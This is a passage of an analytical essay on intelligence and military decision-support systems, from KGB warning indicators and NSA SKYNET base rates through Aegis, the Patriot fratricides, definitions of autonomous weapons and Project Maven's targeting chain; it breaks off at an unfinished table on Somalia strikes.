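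The fault in the reports lay in what the KGB asked for. It asked officers for signs of attack and rewarded those who found some, so the reports could mislead even if every computer worked correctly. Some of the people involved saw this. In 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, worried that false indicators might deceive the service. Markus Wolf, his East German counterpart, wanted constant checks on whether events amounted to a crisis at all. Wolf's service was the KGB's most active helper and could at least partly cover 226 of the 292 indicators. Adding indicators to the list would have produced more reports without making any of them more informative.

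American analysts made the opposite mistake without a computer model. In two estimates in 1984, they declared that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war, though they had very little evidence about what those leaders thought. The board recommended that analysts set out several explanations, where the KGB's question had allowed only one, and that they give each a rough probability and state the consequences of wrongly rejecting it.

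### Forecasting at the CIA

The CIA was also trying out artificial intelligence in these years. Declassified papers show that it had a steering group on the subject by 1983, but they contain more about plans for expert systems than about any effect on the agency's intelligence estimates. Policon, a forecasting program that the CIA began to use in 1982, is better documented. Its rules came from a theory of bargaining and specialists supplied only estimates, so it was not quite an expert system. Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst, described it in the agency's journal in 1987.

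The analysts first listed the groups with a stake in some foreign decision. They estimated what each group wanted, how much influence it had and how much it cared. Suppose a government is deciding how far to cut a fuel subsidy. These numbers are invented:

| Group | Cut it wants | Influence | How much it cares | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 0% | 20 | 0.9 | 18 |
| Ruling party | 40% | 25 | 0.8 | 20 |
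| Finance ministry | 100% | 55 | 0.5 | 27.5 |

In the simplest version of the method, the forecast is the weighted median, the position with no more than half the total weight on either side. The weights total 65.5, and counting from the army's end, the sum passes half of that, 32.75, at the ruling party, so the forecast is that party's position, a cut of 40 per cent. On influence alone, the finance ministry would have had a majority and abolished the subsidy, but it doesn't care enough about the issue to use its power.

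Feder reported that the program's forecasts were right about 90 per cent of the time. The ordinary analysts did about as well, but their forecasts were vaguer. Feder worked with the method himself, so this was not an independent test. The program's information also came from the agency's own country specialists, and using it may mainly have made them spell out what they already knew. But the program's question was better than the KGB's because the answer could fall anywhere between no cut and total abolition.

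### Total Information Awareness

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials wanted to find terrorists they had not yet identified. In 2002 DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office, whose main programme was Total Information Awareness. John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, ran the office. He reasoned that people who plan an attack leave traces, because they have to rent rooms, buy materials, travel and move money. He thought the combination of these transactions might be suspicious even if each one looked innocent.

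Analysts would invent plots and work out which records each plot would leave behind. Software would then search for those patterns in government and commercial databases, potentially including records of payments, travel, communications and medical treatment. Unlike an ordinary investigation, which starts with a suspect, this one would have searched everyone's records to find suspects.

In late 2002, newspapers and civil-liberties groups attacked Total Information Awareness as surveillance of the whole population. Poindexter was poorly placed to reassure them because a jury had convicted him of lying to Congress in the Iran–Contra affair, although an appeals court later overturned the verdict. Early in 2003, Senator Ron Wyden won restrictions on any use of the system against Americans. DARPA renamed it Terrorism Information Awareness, but opposition continued. That summer, Poindexter resigned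 after another of the office's projects became public, a market in which traders could have bet on political events in the Middle East. In September, Congress ended the program's funding and closed the office.

Privacy was the main reason, and a good one, but critics also questioned whether the idea could work. Attacks are so rare that analysts have few real examples to learn a pattern from, and the patterns they invent may fit many harmless people. The programme never ran on the records of a whole population, so there is no error rate to settle the question. Congress still let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the research had moved to an office at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications.

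### Couriers and phone records in Pakistan

The NSA later tried something similar in Pakistan with SKYNET, a project that ranked phones and shared its name with the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. According to the NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), slides leaked by Edward Snowden, analysts began with a handful of phones that belonged to known couriers and looked for others that "behave similarly". They used metadata, which records when and where people use their phones and whom they contact, but not what they say. They scanned about 55 million "selectors", identifiers such as phone numbers, for phones seen in Pakistan that had not left that country or Afghanistan.

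According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, the calculation used 80 variables for each phone user. The classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees. An algorithm grows each tree from a random part of the examples. One tree might test whether a phone makes the same long journey every month, and then whether its owner switches it off on the way. The phone's score is the share of trees that classify its user as a courier.

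The NSA's training examples were seven pairs of identifiers from known couriers. It set aside each courier in turn, trained the program on the others, and checked whether the program could pick out the missing one. For comparison, it used 100,000 random Pakistani phones and assumed that none belonged to a target. Someone has to choose the cut-off score, and raising it flags fewer innocent people but misses more couriers. The NSA reported that with a cut-off that missed half the couriers, the program wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones. With more training examples, that rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

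Both rates sound tiny, but they apply to 55 million phones:

55,000,000 × 0.0018 = 99,000

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400

How many of the flagged phones would belong to couriers depends on how many couriers there are, which nobody outside the agency knows and perhaps nobody inside it does. Suppose there are 200. The program finds half of them, so at the better error rate the chance that a flagged phone is a courier's is

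100 / (100 + 4,400) ≈ 2.2 per cent

About 44 of every 45 flagged phones would belong to people who aren't couriers. At the first error rate, the figure would be about 990 of every 991. If Pakistan had 10,000 couriers, about half the phones flagged at the lower error rate would belong to couriers. The program's error rate would be the same, but couriers would be more common. Statisticians call the proportion of couriers in the population the base rate. Someone who hears only "0.008 per cent" will almost certainly overestimate the odds that a flagged person is a courier.

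The rates are uncertain. If the NSA used the same 100,000 phones for its second test, 0.008 per cent amounts to eight phones, and another random sample might easily have given four or fourteen. The miss rate of one half is even less certain because it is based on only seven couriers. Patrick Ball, a statistician who studies human rights abuses, called the agency's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of how it trained the program, as Privacy International reports in *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*. Setting aside each courier in turn does prevent the crudest mistake, testing a program on cases it has already learned, but the seven couriers the agency had found may not resemble the ones it hadn't.

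The NSA's program ranked phones, so analysts could look only at the top of the list and did not have to treat 99,000 phones as suspects. They examined the first 100, where phones the agency was already monitoring appeared 46 times as often as chance would predict. The NSA took this as a hopeful sign that the detector worked "in the wild". The result was some evidence of that, but it measured agreement with the agency's earlier suspicions, so the program would also score well if it repeated errors in those suspicions.

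This seems to have happened with Ahmad Zaidan, who ran Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad. SKYNET flagged him, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016), which notes that he often travelled to conflict areas to report. The agency's records already listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A journalist who interviews militants has to travel much as their couriers do. The program was meant to find phones that behaved like couriers' phones, and his did, so in a sense it worked correctly. The error was in taking that match to mean that he worked for al-Qaeda. A lower false-alarm rate would not have fixed this, because the agency would probably have scored him as a success.

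### Whether SKYNET chose people to kill

Several headlines from 2016 went further. The Benton Institute's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises an Ars Technica article that connected the project with American drone strikes. It quotes Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, as saying in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark is good evidence that phone records helped to select people for strikes, but not that SKYNET did.

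The slides describe the results as preliminary and do not specify how anyone would use them. Popular Science noted that the agency might since have refined or abandoned the method. No public document shows whether a name from the ranking ever reached a strike list, what other evidence officials would have required, or whether anyone died because of a score. The claim of thousands of deaths also fits poorly with the dates. The drone campaign in Pakistan began in 2004 and peaked in 2010, and in June 2012 the analysts were still reporting early experiments. American intelligence also had a reason to leave couriers alive, having found Osama bin Laden by following one. SKYNET may still have contributed to some deaths.

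### A language model trained on intercepted calls

In March 2025, Harry Davies and Yuval Abraham reported in the Guardian, in a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, that Israel's signals-intelligence service, Unit 8200, had been building a large language model for its surveillance data, trained on intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages in Arabic. Their sources said the unit wanted a tool like a chatbot that would answer questions about the people it was monitoring. Such a tool differs from SKYNET, which could produce only a score, and from the software behind the army's target lists in Gaza. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had put it to use.

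SKYNET's designers had to choose one question in advance, but they could measure how often the program got it wrong. A chatbot of this kind would let each officer ask new questions all day, with no known error rate for any of them. It would also make the KGB's mistake very easy to repeat. An officer who asks what links a man has to militants has already assumed that there are some, and a model trained to be helpful may offer a cousin, a joke or a misheard word as evidence. The answer is written in confident prose, without a score like SKYNET's to show that it is a guess. It would be safer to ask for the calls that point each way and read them, but officers with poor Arabic, who need the tool most, are the least able to do so.

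## When advice becomes action in air defence and in law

A score from SKYNET could harm nobody until a person acted on it. Air-defence systems also estimate what an unseen object is, but some can fire at it too, and the crew can often choose whether to allow this. Whether such a system is only advising depends on what its outputs can cause before a person next acts. If they can only change a display, the system is supporting a decision, but if one can launch a missile, the system has autonomy of execution, at least while it stays in that mode.

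### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for such comparisons comes from research on underwater robots. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people control vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance. At MIT, where Sheridan and Verplank worked, an operator could teach an arm to take a nut off a bolt. The arm gave the nut half a turn, pulled, measured the resistance and repeated this until the nut came free. Neither "manual" nor "automatic" describes the arm well, because the operator chose the task but the computer determined when it was finished.

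Sheridan and Verplank therefore proposed ten levels of automation, running from full human control of a task to full machine control. Slightly simplified, the version that Sheridan and two colleagues published in 2000 reads:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | nothing; a person decides and acts |
| 2 | lists the options |
| 3 | narrows them to a few |
| 4 | suggests one |
| 5 | carries out its suggestion if a person approves |
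| 6 | gives a person limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | acts, then always informs a person |
| 8 | acts, and informs a person who asks |
| 9 | acts, and informs a person if it decides to |
| 10 | decides everything and acts, ignoring people |

The important boundary for what an output can set off is between levels 5 and 6, because a level 6 weapon fires if its operator faints and a level 5 weapon does not. Levels 7 to 10 differ only in what people find out afterwards.

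Suppose, hypothetically, that software classifies 100 objects as incoming missiles, that 90 of them are missiles and 10 are friendly aircraft, and that the operator is still undecided about a fifth of each group when time runs out. At level 5, 18 missiles get through. At level 6, the system engages those 18 but also fires at two friendly aircraft. Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 are missiles. At level 5, two missiles get through, and at level 6, the system engages those two but also fires at 18 friendly aircraft. A mode that makes sense during a mass attack can therefore be disastrous when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, even if the software and the operator are no worse than before.

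A single level of automation is too crude a description of most real systems, because they may do one part of a job alone and leave another entirely to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. FRESH, the Pacific Fleet's ship-scheduling program, might be rated as follows. The ratings are rough because the ten levels describe choices and have to be stretched to fit the other functions.

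| Function | What FRESH did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | received fault reports that staff typed in | 1 |
| Analysis | compared every ship's readiness with a threshold and reported the alerts each day | 7 |
| Choice | ranked the possible replacements and put one first | 4 |
| Action | could not send an order, or even an approved schedule | 1 |

It would be a mistake to average these. FRESH's average is 3.25. A missile that a sailor aims and launches by hand, and that then steers itself to the target, might score 1 for the first three functions and 10 for action, which also averages 3.25. For autonomy of execution, the figure to look at is the lower of the last two scores, because a human step in either choice or action is enough to interrupt the chain. The condition is

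min(choice, action) ≥ 6

FRESH and the hand-launched missile both score 1 on this measure, while a landmine scores 10. Two engineers might rate any one function a level or two apart, but they should seldom disagree about which side of the line a system falls on.

Each step up the scale takes some control over choice and action away from people, but this is less true of sensing and analysis. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) argues that these technologies might increase human control by giving people a better understanding of their surroundings, although armed forces could also lose control if they introduce the technologies carelessly. Parasuraman and colleagues make the related point that automation changes what people do rather than simply replacing them. A radar operator who no longer has to plot aircraft by hand still has the surprisingly hard task of reading numbers off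 a screen correctly.

### What Aegis showed and what its crew believed

Aegis, the air-defence system of American cruisers and destroyers, combines a radar, computers, displays, launchers and missiles. The Navy first deployed it in 1983, on a new class of cruisers. Young (1992), in *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants*, calls it "highly automated" and explains that people could not do the necessary calculations by hand once radar directed anti-aircraft weapons.

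USS *Vincennes* was one of these cruisers. On 3 July 1988 it was chasing Iranian gunboats through the Strait of Hormuz, inside Iranian waters, when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas on a half-hour trip to Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack. It did not answer their radio warnings, and the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board, according to *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) from ADST, an American archive of diplomatic history.

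Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which had the ship's recorded data. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his findings with the first public account, given by Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Crowe presumably relied on reports from the ship, so his account is a fair guide to what the crew believed. The last row draws on ADST.

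| | First account | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | more than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Height | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Route | outside the normal air corridor | inside the corridor |
| Identification signal | military | civilian |

The difference in the second row matters most, because a fighter about to attack may well dive, while an airliner that has just taken off climbs. Aegis had the right height throughout, but its large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to read the height on a smaller display, remember it, read it again and work out the change, all while the ship was in a gun battle.

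The military signal probably came from another aircraft. An operator checking the airliner's signal had to keep the equipment pointed at the airliner as it moved. The inquiry thought that a sailor had left it aimed at Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and had picked up the signal of a warplane on the ground. Later writers have proposed a similar explanation for the imagined dive. *Vincennes* and another ship had each given the airliner a track number. The network kept the other ship's number and reassigned *Vincennes*'s number to a distant American warplane, which was descending. Anyone who typed in the old number would have read correct figures for that warplane instead of the airliner's.

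According to the *Vincennes* inquiry's findings, the computer had the better evidence, and the crew misread it or talked themselves out of it. That is almost the opposite of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, yet the case is often cited as an example of it. *Wired for War* (2009), by the political scientist P. W. Singer, describes a crew who trusted their computer over the evidence. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, reporting on leaked results, treated the findings as clearing the machine. That goes too far, because a display that makes a climb hard to see contributes to the mistake when people miss one. The Pentagon seems to have accepted this. Frank Carlucci, the defence secretary, promised changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody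 faced discipline, and the memorandum approving the findings, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), withdrew an administrative censure that a lower command had reported.

Of the four functions, sensing was highly automated in Aegis that day, and choice was automated very little. The captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, and his ship's machinery carried out the decision. Aegis was therefore a decision-support system under the test of what an output could set off. It still contributed to 290 deaths, which shows that the test separates advice from action but does not measure danger.

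### Who fired the Patriots

Patriot is an American land-based system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. According to Blanchard and Bruun, its operator decides whether to engage a target in manual mode, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. Both modes use the same radar, software and missiles. Manual mode would rate roughly level 5 for action, and auto-fire mode roughly level 6, as long as somebody is watching and has time to intervene.

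During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published the following year, found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because the aircraft's flight path matched a profile the inquiry considered far too broad. The Tornado did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had lost power. The battery had poor contact with its headquarters because its own communications equipment had not yet arrived.

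The crew had about a minute to decide. Acting on the machine's incorrect advice, they fired because they believed a missile was coming at their own radar. The inquiry accepted that they had followed their rules for self-defence, but criticised training that taught crews to react to generic threats rather than to look for false alarms.

In the second case, on 2 April, a battery near Karbala shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. An American military inquiry found that Patriot had mistaken his aircraft for a ballistic missile. The fullest public account is in *Army of None* (2018) by Paul Scharre, a former soldier who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. He writes that after the Tornado was shot down, crews kept their launchers on standby to prevent accidental firing. When a false missile track appeared on the screens, an officer ordered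 a battery to bring its launchers to "ready". She meant to prepare for a possible engagement, but the battery was in automatic mode, so the launchers fired as soon as they became ready.

A human act came between the false track and the launch, and it caused the launch, but nobody had decided to shoot. The test therefore needs refining, or any press of a button would turn an autonomous weapon back into a decision-support system. The act has to be a decision about its effect, made by a person who knows the act will cause that effect. By this standard, Patriot was a decision-support system in March and an autonomous weapon in April, though the two crews probably felt much the same about what they were doing.

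A system can have effects even without firing. On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot reasonably took this for an enemy about to shoot and fired a missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 summary. Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft had made about 41,000 flights. With so many friendly aircraft passing Patriot batteries, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually. The board also noted that the system's procedures were largely automatic and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software. Both would have suited a heavy missile attack, in which an undecided operator lets 18 missiles through. Iraq in 2003 was much closer to the opposite case, with few missiles and many friendly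 aircraft. The board wanted operators to have more control, better identification of friendly aircraft and better links between batteries and the rest of the force.

### A category that depends on settings

Blanchard and Bruun conclude from systems like Patriot that whether something is an autonomous weapon system or decision support can depend on its configuration, its rules of engagement and who commands it, as well as on its design. They suggest asking under what conditions a system works as one or the other, what other equipment it is connected to, and who has to authorise what. In some experimental programmes, for example, engineers have linked decision-support software directly to fire-control systems so that the software can aim a weapon for the user, which leaves one human step instead of several.

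They go further, arguing that a recommender can effectively become a weapon if its operator passively approves everything. That claim differs from the one about Patriot's switch, whose position can be read by someone who knows the equipment. Judging whether approval is passive requires knowing how the operator was thinking. It therefore seems better to treat weak approval as a defect in the human decision and to reserve "autonomy of execution" for systems that need no approval.

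The argument about settings is persuasive for air defence, but a category that depends on settings is very hard to verify. An inspector can count launchers in a satellite photograph but can't see what mode they are in. A government could keep every battery in manual mode through a decade of inspections, then switch them all to automatic on the first night of a war, and it would have broken no rule until that night.

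The same difficulty has arisen in arms control. In 1994, the United States and Russia agreed to stop aiming their nuclear missiles at each other. Neither could verify the other's compliance, and either could have re-aimed its missiles within minutes. The agreement may have had some value as a gesture, but few people felt safer because of how the missiles were set.

One partial remedy is for systems to record their mode, every recommendation and every approval. Blanchard and Bruun count such audit trails among the measures that would help with both kinds of system. Without recorded data, no one would know that Flight 655 was climbing. But records help only after the event, and they belong to the armed force under investigation. A physical gap, like the missing link between FRESH and the ships, is more reassuring than a setting, because an inspector with access to the headquarters could have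 confirmed it. But the Navy could have added that link within months, so such a gap mainly provides time.

The difficulty of verification is a bigger problem for treaties that rely on such categories than for the categories themselves. A navy can check the settings on its own ships to see what they can currently do, but other countries have to take those settings on trust.

### Judging each target or judging in advance

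The mode also determines when people apply the law of war. The law requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, to avoid civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage, and to take precautions. Blanchard and Bruun note that users of an autonomous weapon must make these judgements before activating it, whereas decision support informs the judgements people make about each attack.

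A Patriot crew in manual mode can judge whether a particular object is a missile. A crew that switches to automatic mode has to judge in advance whether they may lawfully shoot everything that will match the profile in the area while the mode stays on. That judgement may be right at noon but wrong an hour later, when a squadron comes home by a different route. It becomes less reliable the longer the mode stays on and the more the airspace changes, which is why most proposals for regulating autonomous weapons limit how long and over what area the weapons can operate.

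With decision support, a person makes the judgement at the right moment, but the machine's output has shaped it. The commander of the *Vincennes* judged a particular aircraft moments before firing, but he relied on a false report of its height. For Blanchard and Bruun, the legal question is therefore how far people may rely on a machine's output when they assess an attack, and international law has not settled it.

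It is also unclear whether states must legally review such software before their armies use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states that have joined the protocol to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare would be lawful. This obligation plainly covers autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report that the Red Cross wants the same reviews for decision support built into weapon platforms and for software that influences how armed forces use their weapons. States have not yet dealt with the question systematically. If they accepted the Red Cross's view, some target-recommending programs would need legal review without any new treaty. But states carry out the reviews themselves and seldom publish them.

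### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Meaningful Human Command* that no definition of a fully autonomous weapon system is yet universally accepted. They write that the most cited definition comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) set out its own in 2021, and a group of government experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has been working on another in Geneva. The definitions sound alike, so comparing how each would apply to a Patriot battery in automatic mode is more revealing.

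| | What makes a weapon autonomous | An automatic Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | counts as autonomous, but needs no special senior review if operators supervise it and it defends a crewed site against urgent or mass attack |
| ICRC | it selects and applies force to targets without human intervention | acceptable against missiles, within limits on time, area and situation |
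| UN experts' draft | it can identify and/or select, and engage, a target without human intervention in those tasks | counts as autonomous; the rules that would follow are not settled |

The battery's classification would change under all three once its crew switched it to manual. The directive explicitly counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it, which places the line between levels 5 and 6. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it lets the department decide what is appropriate and doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

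The ICRC would forbid much more. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and to strictly limit the rest. It also gives the clearest of the three explanations of the term. After activation, the weapon launches a strike in response to what its sensors detect, so its user doesn't choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the strike will happen. That description fits the battery near Karbala well, but not the *Vincennes*.

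The UN draft may have the broadest wording. A person might choose a particular tank and fire a missile that has to find it again on arrival. Under the directive, the missile is only semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target. Under the draft's phrase "identify and/or select", a lawyer could argue that the missile is autonomous because it identifies the target itself. Definitions can also be so narrow that they cover almost nothing. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban, but its definition required that the weapon be impossible to stop once started, which would have excluded any weapon with an off switch. Hepworth and colleagues call China's criteria "technologically and logically implausible".

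By early October 2026, no treaty specifically governed autonomous weapons. The expert group's mandate ends this year, and it is due to report to a review conference in November. It works by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC jointly called for binding rules by the end of 2026, a deadline that now seems almost certain to be missed. According to Hepworth and colleagues, the group has replaced the phrase "meaningful human control" with ["context-appropriate human judgement and control"], which is closer to the American wording and leaves more open to interpretation.

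Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing the standard of "control" with "meaningful human command". They argue that "control" assumes people supervise machines in detail, which becomes impractical as machines do more. Their alternative is modelled on the way many Western armies run operations, in which a commander states the purpose and the limits and trusts subordinates to work out the rest. The idea suits a battery in automatic mode, because nobody can supervise it shot by shot. But it works among soldiers because a subordinate can see that an order no longer serves its purpose and question it. A launcher cannot do this, even when the commander's purpose would be clear to any human listener, as the officer's was near Karbala. Hepworth and colleagues partly concede this, rating several principles of this style of command as only partly applicable to machines.

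Ekelhof objects to all three definitions because they focus on the moment when a weapon selects its target. In NATO's targeting cycle, political leaders have approved broad sets of targets and staff have drawn up a prioritised list before anyone assigns a weapon. She suggests that intelligence staff arguably do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. A program that picked every target on the list would not count as an autonomous weapon under any of the definitions if a pilot dropped the bombs. She would rather the debate address autonomous targeting.

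She is right that the definitions leave out this work, but that doesn't mean they should include it. Somebody still has to act on a list, which gives people a chance to catch an error, even if they use it poorly, whereas a launcher in automatic mode gives them no such chance. Using a single term for both would hide this difference, which separated the two Patriot cases.

### Three ways to bring decision support under international rules

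No international forum deals specifically with military decision support. Blanchard and Bruun set out three courses for governments and find some justification for each.

Governments could add decision support to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Over a decade, these talks have built expertise on how people work with machines that select targets, and the main concerns about the two kinds of system overlap. But the Geneva group that holds the talks has deliberately avoided tying its work to any one technology, so it could miss problems specific to artificial intelligence. It could also run out of time, because decision support covers so many uses, from drawing up target lists to managing spare parts.

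A separate process could cover these wider uses and borrow from the regulation of artificial intelligence in fields such as medicine and policing. But agreeing on its agenda would take years, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons, because some systems would fall under both.

Governments could instead choose not to treat decision support as a separate category and rely on general principles for military AI, such as those from the summits on responsible military AI that began in 2023. This is the most flexible option and the easiest to agree on, but the principles would probably be too vague for a Patriot crew or the designer of a target list to know what to do differently.

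Blanchard and Bruun do not choose among these, although they recommend that states consider a dedicated process. Their argument about settings is one reason to divide the subject. If two treaties covered the two categories, a Patriot battery would pass from one to the other whenever its crew turned a switch. Systems connected directly to a weapon therefore belong in the existing talks, whatever their mode. Software that draws up target lists days before an attack raises different questions, mostly about data and how carefully people check the lists, and could reasonably have its own forum. Governments that can't agree on either could still make a modest start by requiring every weapon with an automatic mode to record when that mode was on and who turned it on.

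## Project Maven and its use in war, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven began with the much smaller job of searching drone video and now helps draw up target lists. In 2017 American drones were recording far more video than anyone could watch, and analysts searched it frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment, according to Newsmax.

Google was the first company to supply Project Maven's artificial intelligence. In 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter against the work, several engineers resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. It also published principles that ruled out work on weapons, though it has since dropped that restriction. Palantir took Google's place and eventually became the main contractor.

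Maven was already in use by then. Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson writes in *Project Maven* (2026) that the military introduced it in Iraq and Syria in December 2017. It reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, the same month. This report takes her dates from *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

Maven's first models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and at times below 10 per cent, according to figures from Manson's book cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). An accuracy of 30 per cent could mean that the software found only 30 of every 100 trucks, so analysts who relied on it would miss 70. It could also mean that only 30 of every 100 boxes the software drew contained trucks, so analysts would waste time on the other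 70 or mistake them for trucks. Manson reported in Bloomberg that by 2024 Maven could correctly identify a tank about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

Two additions brought Maven closer to DARPA's old plan for Battle Management. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which puts the findings of many sensors on one map and lets staff plan attacks from it. The Pentagon later added large language models so officers without technical training could query the system in ordinary English. In a 2024 study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Emelia Probasco reported that an American army corps using Maven in exercises needed about 20 people for targeting work that had occupied some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. In 2026 the deputy defence secretary told Pentagon leaders that the Maven Smart System would become a "program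 of record", which secures its use across the armed forces.

### One detection, from sensor to strike

Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher drives out of a shed in southern Iran. Staff have already chosen which areas the drones and satellites watch, which affects what Maven can find. Maven now receives more than 179 data feeds, according to Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). They include drone video, satellite images, radar signals and electronic communications.

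A trained classifier searches the video, draws a box around the truck and labels it "launcher" with a score of, say, 0.81. Nobody takes part in this step, although people chose the training images and the cut-off score.

The software then has to work out whether the truck in the video is also the source of a military radio signal that another sensor has picked up. This is called fusion. Maven's method isn't public, but a common test takes the distance d between the two reported positions, divides it by their combined uncertainty, and treats them as one object if

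d / √(σ₁² + σ₂²) < 3

Each σ is the typical error of one sensor. If the signal's position is uncertain by 300 metres and the truck's by 20, and they are 400 metres apart, the result is about 1.3, so the program joins them. A bread van parked 500 metres from the signal would score about 1.7 and also pass. If the van is the only vehicle in the video, the program will attach a military signal to it. A sailor on the *Vincennes* probably made much the same mistake by hand when he attributed a warplane's signal to Flight 655.

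Maven next proposes the truck as a potential target, and a staff member accepts or rejects it. The language model contributes at this step. During the war with Iran, that model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. Claude helps planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), an article by Jon Lindsay, a scholar of international relations and former naval intelligence officer. The New York Times (2026) described a narrower role, reporting that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The two accounts may differ mostly in wording, since a point of interest at the top of a list is close to a nominated target.

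Once a target is accepted, Maven recommends weapons to strike it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that the program identified the friendly unit best placed to strike and proposed courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The ranking depends on the criteria the program uses. For example, a rocket battery might hit a truck in four minutes, while an aircraft with a smaller bomb might take fifteen. The rockets would rank first if speed mattered most, but the aircraft would if the priority were to protect houses beside the road. An officer picks an option or asks for others.

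A commander then has to approve the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. This approval is separate from the earlier acceptance of a target. Manson describes an artillery targeter who started as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each item. He was apparently accepting potential targets as they came up on his screen. His clicks did not launch strikes, but the commander who later approves a strike relies on targets having been accepted in this way.

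After approval, a crew fires the weapon. A drone or satellite then takes new pictures, which software can compare with the old ones, and analysts judge whether the strike destroyed the launcher and whether it hurt anyone else. Officials have said little in public about Maven's part in this assessment.

On the ten-level scale of automation, Maven's proposals are at about level 4 and the strike at level 5 at most, so the system does not carry out strikes autonomously. But users can now plan a strike in minutes rather than hours or days, by clicking and dragging in a single program, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. An early mistake about a target also carries through to later steps. If the label is right 80 per cent of the time, the match with the radio signal 90 per cent, and the judgement that the truck is hostile 90 per cent, then all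 three are right only about 65 per cent of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Better image recognition would not remove the last kind of error. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. By Shabibi's account, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Three farm labourers were inside, on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If this account is correct, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was about who was in it, which a program trained to find vehicles cannot determine.

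### Somalia before and after Maven

The number of strikes that Maven has contributed to is secret, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't. Airwars compared two periods instead. It took the two years before Maven reached Somalia in December 2017 and the two years after, and counted every strike that its sources attributed to American forces. Bot Mutiny reports these results:

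| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
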